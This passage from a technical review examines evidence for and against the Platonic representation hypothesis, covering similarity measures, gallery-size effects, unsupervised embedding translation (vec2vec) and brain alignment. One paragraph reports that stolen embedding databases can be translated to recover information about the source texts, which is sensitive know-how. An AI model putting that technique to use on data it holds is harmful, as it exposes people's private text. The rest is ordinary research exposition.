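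They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The algorithm sorts all pairs of inputs by distance and, starting from the shortest, links each pair that earlier links have not already connected, directly or indirectly. A tree on *n* inputs always has *n* − 1 links, and spanning-tree overlap is the share of those links that two models have in common. In the four-input example, both models give the tree *p–q*, *q–r*, *r–s*, so the overlap is 1.0, even though the last link has length 12 in one model and 990 in the other.

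The tree is global because it must connect all the inputs. If a model arranges its inputs in two tight clusters that are far apart, each input's nearest neighbours all lie in its own cluster. Neighbour overlap therefore gives no information about how the clusters are connected, but the tree must include a link between them.

With the same calibration, the same 204 pairs all had significant spanning-tree overlap. The overlap also grew with model size. Within families of language models, the average correlation between size and similarity was 0.91 for neighbour overlap and 0.77 for spanning-tree overlap. You et al. conclude that agreement about links extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

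They then tested distances by giving a shared link less weight when the two models disagreed about its length. They first divided the distances in each model by that model's 90th percentile, to put both on a common scale. A link with scaled lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ then received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where *τ* sets the strictness, with lower values being stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at *τ* = 1, for 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1, and for less than 0.0001 at *τ* = 0.01.

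At *τ* = 1, neighbour overlap kept 86% of its calibrated value and spanning-tree overlap kept 83%. These figures fell to 39% and 35% at *τ* = 0.1, and both were about 6% at *τ* = 0.01. The models therefore agree only roughly on distances, and equally so at local and global scales.

A stricter rule has to lower the scores, so the change in the trend with model size is more informative. Shrinking all the scores by the same proportion would leave the ranking of the models, and therefore the trend, unchanged. But between the loosest setting and the strictest one (*τ* = 0.0001), the average correlation with language-model size fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for neighbours and from 0.65 to 0.13 for the tree. The trends with vision-model size also weakened. Noise may explain part of the drop, since the average score at the strictest setting was less than 0.3% of its original value. You et al. found the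 same overall pattern when they replaced distances with cosine similarities, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

### How much the spanning tree adds

Neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap ranked the 204 model pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues read this as local and global structure converging together. In October 2026, Dai Shi and four colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the two scores instead measure nearly the same thing.

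Their argument starts from the fact that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left out that link, swapping it in for a longer one would make the tree shorter. These nearest-neighbour links always make up at least half of the tree, and they made up 84% to 85% of it in the real models that Shi and colleagues examined. Spanning-tree overlap therefore depends heavily on whether the models give each input the same nearest neighbour.

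Shi and colleagues measured this on 136 pairs of vision and language models. About 88% of the links that two models' trees shared were nearest-neighbour links, and only the rest, which they call bridges, could be evidence of agreement beyond that scale. Nearest-neighbour links make up 84% to 85% of any one tree, so a bridge was roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as a nearest-neighbour link. Models shared more bridges than chance would predict in 93% of pairs at their middle layers and in every pair at their last layers. Some agreement therefore does extend beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues did not find clear evidence that it grows with model size. Among the BLOOMZ language models, which are fine-tuned versions of BLOOM, the correlation between bridge overlap and size at the last layer was 0.57, which was not statistically significant.

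### Ordering the measures from weak to strong

Shi and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises partly because each group applied a test of a different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. They arrange the tests in a lattice, a partial order in which some tests are stronger than others and some cannot be ranked against each other. A simplified version looks like this, with the strongest test at the top:

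| What the two models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The endpoint of the Platonic hypothesis |
| All distances, up to one overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with rank correlation |
| Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | Spanning-tree overlap |

Perfect agreement in one row guarantees perfect agreement in every row below it, except that neither of the last two rows guarantees the other. The four-input example passes the spanning-tree test but fails the test on the order of distances, because *p–r* is longer than *r–s* in model A but shorter in model B.

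The lattice also suggests a simple way for models to share neighbours but not distances. Two models might rank all pairs of inputs by distance in the same order, while one stretches the long distances more than the other. Their neighbours and trees would match perfectly, but their CKA would be lower. If this explained the real results, the models would agree on the order of all the distances as well as on neighbours.

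Shi and colleagues tested this on pretrained vision and language models. They first fitted a straight-line relation between the squared distances in the two models, then allowed any relation that preserves order. Allowing the more flexible relation explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch in the typical pair of models. Most of the mismatch is therefore disagreement about which pairs of inputs are closer than others, rather than a simple stretch of the distances. This supports Gröger and colleagues' view that agreement on neighbours coexists with real disagreement elsewhere.

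### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues about the loss of the CKA trend. They give an exact formula for the average CKA between two layers after shuffling:

$$\text{chance level} = \frac{\sqrt{P_A\,P_B}}{n-1}$$

Here *P* is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the inputs effectively vary along. If a layer spreads its inputs equally along 50 directions and very little along the others, *P* is about 50, whether the layer has 500 units or 5,000. With 1,024 inputs, two such layers have a chance level of about 0.05. The chance level therefore depends on *P* rather than the layer's width. *P* often increases with width but can vary widely between layers of one model.

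This variation creates a problem when researchers calibrate the maximum over all pairs of layers, because the highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.40 for a small model and 0.50 for a large one, and the highest chance level of any pair is 0.10 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model looks less similar. This happens even if the layers that scored 0.50 have a chance level of only 0.10. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

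To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues calibrated the maximum CKA in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and similarity, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Sizes (billions of weights) | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
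| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the calibration threshold followed the highest chance level among the layers, as their explanation requires. The trend remained only in Pythia, where the uncalibrated score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. They then compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last layer of each model, instead of taking the maximum. With the 2024 study's preprocessing, which clips extreme values and scales every vector to length 1, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

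The evidence for their explanation is mixed. Before computing the similarity scores, they used features of the individual models to predict that calibration would weaken the trend in LLaMA-1 and Pythia. They were right about LLaMA-1 and wrong about Pythia. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, which should remove the mismatch between layers. The trend reversed, to −0.88, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results also come from only three model sizes each, and three sizes can appear in only six orders, so even a perfect trend would occur by chance one time in six.

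### What remains in dispute

All three groups find that neighbour overlap between vision and language models is above chance and that calibration barely affects its trend with model size. However, at least in the BLOOMZ family, two reasonable ways of preparing the same data can give opposite trends. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 without first clipping the extreme values, the trend in neighbour overlap for the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00.

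Whether global similarity grows with capability depends on how researchers choose the layers to compare. A calibrated maximum tests whether the best match between any two layers beats the best match that chance could produce, which is a fair requirement if nobody knows in advance which layers should match. Comparing fixed layers avoids the penalty for searching across layers, but it assumes that the middle layer of a language model corresponds to the middle layer of a vision model. Neither choice is clearly right. Size, width and depth also increase together in most model families, which makes their effects hard to separate.

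The two groups' results for debiased CKA also conflict. Its average chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found that its trend changed by 0.06 or less in each family, while Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Some of the gap may be due to how the groups computed trends. Gröger and colleagues pooled all the language models and ranked them by capability, whereas Shi and colleagues compared models by size within one family at a time.

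The meaning of spanning-tree overlap is also unsettled. Only the tree's bridges could show agreement beyond nearest neighbours, and so far there are too few of them to reveal a reliable trend. The calibrated trends that Gröger et al. and You et al. report for images all come from the same 1,024 captioned pictures. In a set that small, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so agreement about them is a fairly coarse test.

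## Repeating the test with millions of images

Most of the evidence on neighbour overlap between images and text comes from the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with up to 15 million image–caption pairs, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell almost to zero. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but are not converging on one representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from a change in what the score measures.

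### Why 1,024 pictures give a coarse test

Neighbour overlap depends on the gallery, which is the set of items that can count as an input's neighbours. In a gallery of 1,024 pictures of varied subjects, the closest item to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle because there is nothing closer. A vision model and a language model can then have the same nearest neighbour even if they represent cars quite differently. With thousands of cars in the gallery, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that mentions the same make. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they count as a mismatch.

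Koepke and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to measure how close the nearest neighbours are. In the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 in the gallery of 1,024 and 0.91 in a gallery of one million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

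The number of neighbours also matters. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a gallery of 1,024, so the 2024 score measures whether two models agree on roughly which 1% of the gallery is closest to an input. In a gallery of 15 million, the ten nearest neighbours are a far smaller share and are much more closely related.

### Overlap in larger galleries

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery to one million pairs from Wikipedia, then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They first removed near-duplicate images and exact duplicate captions, since these would raise the overlap without showing anything about how the models organise their inputs.

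At *k* = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is a drop from an average of 1.35 shared neighbours per query to about one for every twelve queries. At *k* = 1, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Even 0.008 is more than 10,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, but Koepke and colleagues argue that this comparison is irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every gallery size. Most of the surviving matches they examined in the larger galleries were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels to one side.

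A large gallery does not necessarily make the score collapse. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at *k* = 1 as the gallery grew to one million, and two DINOv2 models kept 0.35 to 0.45. Each pair comes from one model family, which favours high overlap. DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which have no shared training recipe, overlapped less. But none of the same-modality scores fell by more than half, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold over the same range.

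When *k* grew with the gallery, always equal to 1% of it (10,000 neighbours out of a million), the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same at every size. With a million items and *k* = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, but the trend returned when *k* was 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues infer that the 2024 trend reflected agreement about broad categories. They say the same of the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration, which also used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

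This drop is unlikely to be a simple artefact. The overlap at small *k* still fell as the gallery grew when Koepke and colleagues re-chose the best pair of layers at each gallery size, and when they used larger models, other vision models (including CLIP) or language models from other families. It also fell when they replaced the captions of the million Wikipedia images with model-written ones averaging 478 words, although the longer captions raised the scores at every gallery size. A video model and an audio model, each compared with a language model in galleries of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

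### Whether newer language models continue the trend

Koepke and colleagues tested whether similarity to vision models keeps rising as language models improve, using the original 1,024 pairs and method. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark scores to neighbour overlap with DINOv2 for 19 language models from the 2024 study. They then checked how well the line predicted the overlap of 36 newer models.

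They measured the fit with *R*². A value of 1 means the line predicts every model exactly, 0 means it does no better than giving every model the group's average overlap, and a negative value means it does worse than that. The table gives results averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. The last column covers only newer base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or to reason.

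| Benchmark | What it tests | 19 original models | 36 newer models | Newer base models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |

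The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are close to what language models learn in pretraining. It fails on the other four benchmarks, where the strongest newer models are no more similar to DINOv2 than the best older ones. Post-training doesn't explain the failure, because the newer base models also depart from the trend.

Even the partial continuation of the trend depends on how models are grouped and how similarity is measured. On HellaSwag and Wikitext, *R*² turns negative when base models and further-trained models are scored separately. This is partly because each group is then compared with its own average, and the separate groups also contain some extra models. But *R*² is also negative on all six benchmarks when calibrated RSA or CKA replaces neighbour overlap. With CKA, there was little trend to continue, since the line explained at most 32% of the variation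 among the original models.

A negative *R*² means that the old line no longer fits, but not necessarily that similarity has stopped rising. For RSA and CKA, Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves, which flattened over the range of the newer models. Herbst and colleagues found a positive correlation between MMLU accuracy and neighbour overlap, which is compatible with such a plateau if similarity rises among weaker models before levelling off.

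The test kept DINOv2 fixed while the language models improved, and a fixed vision model can cap the similarity by itself. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test language models against vision models that were also improving. The newest language models in the set are open models from 2025, so the result is not direct evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

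### Several captions for one picture

The original test gives each image one caption, but a photograph can have many good descriptions, and one description can fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues tested how much this matters using CycleReward, a dataset with 11 machine-written captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They added the extra captions or images one at a time.

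Adding more images for each prompt lowered neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding more captions for each image lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. Once a prompt has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of each image are mostly the other 11. The text side still has only one copy of the prompt, so its nearest neighbours are other prompts. The two lists stop matching even though neither model has changed. Overlap fell similarly for real Wikipedia images with up to five captions each, and for captions with up to five images each.

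With the same additions, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 for extra images and between 0.47 and 0.50 for extra captions, and RSA was similarly steady. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall in neighbour overlap as a fault of the method rather than evidence against convergence. The same fault may affect their main result. They removed repeated captions from the large galleries only when the wording was identical, so a gallery of 15 million probably contains many pictures that fit a given caption about equally well. Some of the collapse could come from this crowding, although the stable same-modality scores suggest it isn't the only cause.

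### What images and captions share

To find out what kind of agreement remains, Koepke and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which are labelled with 1,000 classes. They had a model describe each image at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They compared each vision-language score with a ceiling, the score that two good models of the same modality reach on the same images. The RSA between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was about 0.82, and the RSA between two models from the same family was about 0.95.

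The similarity between vision and language reached 83% to 92% of the vision ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA. Longer captions raised the similarity until they reached 100 to 250 words, while the same-modality scores stayed high at every length. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, new captions raised RSA between vision and language from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 before the scores levelled off. The short Wikipedia captions used in the 2024 study and in Gröger and colleagues' calibration had therefore lowered the measured similarity.

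CKA and RSA differ because CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the inputs vary most. Koepke and colleagues tested this by sorting each model's directions by how much the images or captions vary along them and rebuilding the representations from only the top few. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The top three accounted for about 30% of the variation in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24 comparisons they ran with 12 language models.

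The remaining directions could be noise, in which case losing agreement there would mean little. But when Koepke and colleagues included these directions, the RSA between two vision models fell by only 0.02, and between two language models by 0.003. The directions therefore hold structure that models of one modality share with each other but not with models of the other. Koepke and colleagues also argue that each model's ordering of the distances keeps getting closer to its own full ordering as the directions are added back. This is weaker evidence, because the rebuilt representation would approach the full one even if the directions held only noise.

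*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a similar concentration in image and text networks trained separately. After a rotation to best align the two networks' representations, their correlation was 0.70 along the leading direction of the text representation and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th direction. The paper adds that noise in the directions with little variation would produce the same decline.

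The ImageNet results only loosely fit a simple split between coarse and fine structure. When Koepke and colleagues ranked distances only among images of the same class, vision and language reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, compared with 51% to 58% for all images together. When they reduced each class to its average, the RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. Both the broad layout of the classes and the order within a class therefore come closer to the ceiling than the full ranking does. Since nearly all pairs in the full ranking join images of different classes, much of the disagreement seems to concern how individual images relate to members of other classes, such as which particular dogs look most like wolves.

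Koepke and colleagues interpret the overall pattern using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A tick's Umwelt is made of differences in warmth, and a bat's is made of echoes. On this reading, vision and language models have overlapping Umwelten, with the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. A similarity score between the two then measures "translation between two differently organized maps, not progress toward a common form".

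This interpretation assumes that the disagreement comes from how the models organise information, not from information missing in the captions. The main evidence is that agreement levelled off as captions got longer, even though a 500-word description should leave out much less than a short caption. This evidence is indirect, because some visual details are hard to put into words at any length. The language model's representation of a caption was also an average over all its words, which may blur the details that longer captions add.

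### The boundary-crossing argument

Shi and colleagues begin with how two models come to disagree about a query's nearest neighbours. Suppose a boundary lies just beyond the *k* items that model A places closest to the query. Model B has the same neighbours unless it moves some of them outside the boundary and other items inside, so the two models' neighbour overlap depends on how many items cross. If the distances around the boundary are widely spaced, small disagreements move few items across. In a larger gallery with the same *k*, the boundary is closer to the query and the items around it are packed more tightly, so disagreements of the same size move more items across.

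A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a gallery has 1,000 items, which model A places at distances 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and so on from the query, and model B's distances differ from these by up to 0.02. The ten nearest items in A are at distances up to 0.60. Only the last two of them can cross a boundary at 0.605, so at least eight of the ten neighbours must match. Now make the gallery a hundred times denser, with items at 0.5001, 0.5002 and so on. The ten nearest items all lie within 0.001 of each other, which is much less than the disagreement between the models. If B's errors are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, only about two of the ten neighbours will match on average. The models disagree by the same amount in both galleries, but the overlap drops from at least 0.8 to about 0.2. If *k* also grows a hundredfold, to 1,000, the boundary returns to 0.60 and the overlap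 is again at least 0.8.

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves a general version of this. The number of neighbours that model B replaces always lies between the number it moves out across a threshold and the number it moves in. Under an independence assumption about the distances, the expected number replaced is close to the expected number of crossings. Stretching all of a query's distances without reordering them changes neither count.

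Shi and colleagues then measured neighbour overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. At *k* = 10, the median overlap for 15 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. They also calculated how steeply overlap fell on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 0 means no change and −1 is the rate at which chance agreement falls. The median slope was −0.57 for pairs of vision and language models, −0.21 for pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for pairs of language models with the same design but different random starts. When *k* grew in proportion to the set, scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 matched to within 4%, which agrees with the stability Koepke and colleagues found at 1%. Shi and colleagues had also planned to use the boundary crossings to predict overlap on new data, but they did not run that test because none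 of their methods for estimating the crossings passed a preliminary check.

In light of the reply, the drop from 0.135 to 0.008 reflects a larger gallery that tests the two models at shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues also call overlap at fixed *k* an increasingly fine-grained measure. The drop therefore does not mean that the models have become less alike, or that they agree less at the 1% scale than the 2024 scores suggested. But language models with different random starts kept their overlap under the same change of scale, so the score also fell because vision and language models disagree about short distances.

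Shi and colleagues conjecture that overlap at fixed *k* approaches one of three limits as a gallery grows indefinitely. The limit is 1 if the two models agree on short distances up to a local change of scale. It is between 0 and 1 if both arrange the inputs smoothly but stretch them differently, and 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. They say the collapse between vision and language is consistent with the last case. If the conjecture holds, the collapse would reflect a real difference between the representations, but only in fine distinctions.

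### Whether convergence requires fine agreement

The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disputes in this field concern which level of agreement counts as "the same", not the data. That describes this exchange fairly well, because both groups find that as the gallery grows, overlap stays stable when *k* is about 1% of the gallery and falls when *k* is small and fixed.

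The hypothesis itself gives a reason to require fine agreement. Huh and colleagues' idealised networks end up with the same table of similarities, so they would share every neighbour in a gallery of any size. Agreement on categories alone would be much less surprising, because photographs and captions from the same internet both separate dogs from cars. Fine agreement is also possible in practice, as the language models with different random starts show.

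Perfect agreement on the single nearest neighbour is too strict a test for vision and language models because images and captions share only part of their information, a limit that Huh and colleagues acknowledged. If a caption gives a car's make but not its pose, no language model, however capable, can learn from it which photographs show the same pose. The test is also too strict for models of one modality, since the neighbours of vision models trained in different ways overlap less as the gallery grows. A fairer standard is the score that models of the same modality reach with the same gallery and the same *k*. Vision and language models fall well short of that too, even with long captions.

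The evidence that agreement rises with capability is also weaker for close neighbours than for distant ones. In the million-item gallery, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 about the nearest 1% of items but not about the nearest ten items. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring the trend at several neighbourhood sizes, to see whether larger models agree more about near neighbours or only about coarse structure. Neither group has yet done this while also improving the vision model, and a fixed vision model may limit how far agreement can rise.

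## Translating between models without matched examples

Every similarity score described so far depends on matched inputs, such as a picture and its caption. A harder test is to find the matches without being given any. If two models arrange their inputs in the same shape, it should be possible to align the arrangements using shape alone and see which points correspond.

The cat, dog and truck from the earlier example show why this can work. The three distances between them are all different (1, 5.1 and 5.4 units), and rotation doesn't change them. Without names on the original or rotated points, only one of the six possible pairings makes all the distances agree. If the three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit, so matching by distance requires a shape that is irregular as well as shared by both models.

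### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, ran this test on text encoders, which turn a passage into one vector so that software can search for passages with similar meanings. Their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge on a common representation space, and that a translation between them can be learned without matched pairs. It is stronger than Huh and colleagues' version because it requires a working translation, but it covers only one modality and one objective at a time.

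Their method, vec2vec, starts from a million vectors from each of two encoders. The passages come from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and the two encoders have no passage in common. For each encoder, vec2vec trains one small network that carries its vectors into a shared space and another that carries vectors back out. Translating from encoder 1 to encoder 2 means going in through the first encoder's entrance and out through the second's exit. Four penalties guide the training:

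1. **Adversarial loss.** Extra networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real vectors of the target encoder, while the translator learns to make them fail. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, where vectors from the two encoders should be indistinguishable.
2. **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
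3. **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should end where it started. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two translations, the penalty on a vector *x* is $\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x\rVert^2$.
4. **Vector space preservation.** The dot products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

The first penalty only makes the translated vectors look right as a group. A translator could satisfy the first three penalties while swapping passages about cooking with passages about football, as long as it swapped them back on the return trip. The fourth penalty discourages such swaps because they usually change how the swapped passages relate to the others. For one pair of encoders, removing either of the last two penalties, or the discriminators in the shared space, cut accuracy from 0.91 to zero.

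To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages and counted how often the nearest vector in the target space belonged to the same passage. They compared five text encoders, which gives 20 directions of translation. Three of the encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on the same older language model, BERT. Their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation, presumably because they inherited BERT's axes, so the six directions among them are a weak test of vec2vec. In the other 14 directions, which connect encoders built on different models, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec reached accuracies of 0.82 to 1.00.

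The table shows a selection, together with results for medical records, which vec2vec did not see in training. It also includes CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned images. CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than the others, so they can't be compared without translation.

| Direction | Untranslated | vec2vec | vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
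| GTR to Stella | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| GTE to E5 (both built on BERT) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| CLIP to Granite | – | 0.72 | – |
| GTE to CLIP | – | 0.00 | – |

Translation between CLIP and the text-only encoders mostly failed, with accuracies from 0.00 to 0.35 into CLIP and 0.00 to 0.72 out of it. On medical records, accuracy across different base models ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. The right record usually still ranked far above chance, but the translator had overfitted to the kind of text it was trained on. For GTE and E5, translation made matching worse, since their untranslated vectors already matched 98% of the records.

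Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between encoders with different base models reached an accuracy of 0.8 in the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair both built on BERT. For the main results, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. If they chose it by accuracy, they relied on matched pairs, which the method is meant not to need.

Someone who steals a database of vectors, but not the encoder, could use the method to translate the vectors into the space of a known encoder and recover some of the text. In a test on 50 corporate emails, this revealed information about up to 80% of them, as judged by a language model.

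### A near-rotation is enough

The networks inside vec2vec can bend a space, so their success doesn't show that two encoders share a shape. A rotation cannot bend anything. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a search for a rotation:

1. Centre both sets of vectors, scale each vector to length 1, and group each set into 20 clusters.
2. Within each encoder, compute the similarities between cluster centres. Pair the clusters of one encoder with those of the other so that the two tables of similarities agree as closely as possible. Repeat this 30 times, because single attempts often go wrong.
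3. Describe each vector by its similarities to the paired centres. These descriptions are comparable across encoders, so each vector from encoder 1 can be paired with the average of its 50 closest counterparts from encoder 2.
4. Find the rotation that best fits these pairs, apply it, form new pairs from the nearest neighbours, and fit again, up to 100 times.

The final map averages successive rotations, so it is only approximately a rotation. With 60,000 texts from Natural Questions, 8,192 of them kept for testing, accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions. Accuracy from E5 to GTR, vec2vec's weakest direction, was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar did not test CLIP or unfamiliar kinds of text, so it is unclear whether a rotation would do better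 where vec2vec failed.

### What accurate translation requires

Translation can pick the right passage out of 8,192 with an accuracy near 1 even when the two models' fine distances differ substantially. After Dar's mapping, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true target was 0.49 to 0.71, although subtracting each encoder's average vector lowers this figure. With 100 independent directions, the highest cosine between a vector and 8,191 unrelated ones would typically be about 0.4, so a true match at 0.5 would usually rank first. A harder test would use candidates on one narrow subject. The medical records are probably closer to that, but they also differ from the training text, so either difference could explain the drop in accuracy.

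Shared training data could also explain much of the success. The five encoders learned from large collections of public text that overlap heavily, and neither paper reports whether translation works between encoders trained on separate collections or between untrained encoders.

Both methods also need the two sets of vectors to come from the same kind of text. In every run, both sets came from Natural Questions, so a cluster in one had a counterpart in the other. If one set came from tweets and the other from medical records, the sets would have different shapes even with identical encoders, and fitting one to the other would pair unrelated passages.

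These results show that the encoders' representations are similar, but not that they converge, because neither paper tests whether translation improves as encoders get better. The only much larger encoder, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, reached accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 when paired with GTE. The small encoders did about as well with GTE, even though they chose among eight times as many candidates.

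### Matching pictures to words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the test across modalities. For each category of image, such as cats, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures. For each category name, they averaged a language model's vectors over several phrases containing it. This gives one table of distances between categories, *X*, and another between names, *Y*. They then looked for the assignment of names to categories that makes the tables agree best:

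$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} l\big(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the name given to category *i*, and *l* measures the mismatch between two distances. This is a quadratic assignment problem. The mismatch from giving one category a name depends on the names of all the others, so the names can't be chosen one at a time. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million assignments, few enough to check, but 20 allow more than 10¹⁸. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues extended an existing solver that can sometimes prove its answer is the best possible.

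On two collections with ten categories each, most of the 32 vision models beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. DINOv2 did best, naming up to 80% of the categories correctly in one collection and 100% in the other. Training method affected accuracy more than model size did, so these results don't support the idea that scale drives the agreement.

The larger tests are easier than they sound because Schnaus and colleagues used the correct names to choose the categories. For each set size, they searched two collections of 100 categories for the ten sets on which the vision and language distances agreed best. Accuracy was high for small sets but fell as they grew, and the accurate matches were mostly for sets of fewer than 40 categories. CLIP, which was trained on paired images and text, did best at most sizes, as expected, while DINOv2's accuracy fell most sharply on one of the two collections.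 These results show that the distances between some categories are similar in both kinds of model, but not that 40 arbitrary categories could be matched without the correct names.

Part of the decline may come from the solver, which could not prove that it had found the best assignment for sets of more than 40 categories. In one test with ten categories, three standard solvers that almost always missed the best assignment got 19% to 38% of the categories right, compared with 100% for the best assignment.

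Schnaus and colleagues also found that vision and language distances agree more under the correct pairing than under shuffled ones. The same holds for untrained networks, so this result is not evidence that training produced the agreement. In their last experiment, they grouped unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten known names. With the best pair of models, this labelled 51% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

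### Aligning human brains

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied Dar's method to people. They used brain scans (fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity) of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. For each person, they trained an encoder that reduces activity in the visual areas to a vector of 128 numbers. The encoders were trained only to give similar vectors for repeated viewings of the same photograph. For each pair of people, they then searched for a rotation that maps one person's vectors onto the other's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen.

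Because a single search can go wrong, the researchers ran ten for each direction and kept the rotations that were most consistent with one another. For example, going from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 should give the same result as going directly from 1 to 3. Checking consistency requires no matched photographs, which they would have needed to pick the most accurate run. They then combined the rotations into one space shared by all eight people.

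The test used 515 held-out photographs that everyone had seen. Each trial took one person's response to a photograph and found the nearest of another person's 515 responses. Guessing would pick the response to the same photograph 0.2% of the time and rank it 258th on average.

| Method | Correct photograph ranked first | Average rank of the correct photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.7% | 189 |
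| Mapping both people into an AI model's space | 35% to 48% | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| Rotations between pairs, no matched photographs | 78% | 2.7 |
| One shared space, no matched photographs | 82% | 2.1 |
| Rotations fitted on up to 485 matched photographs | 88% | 1.7 |

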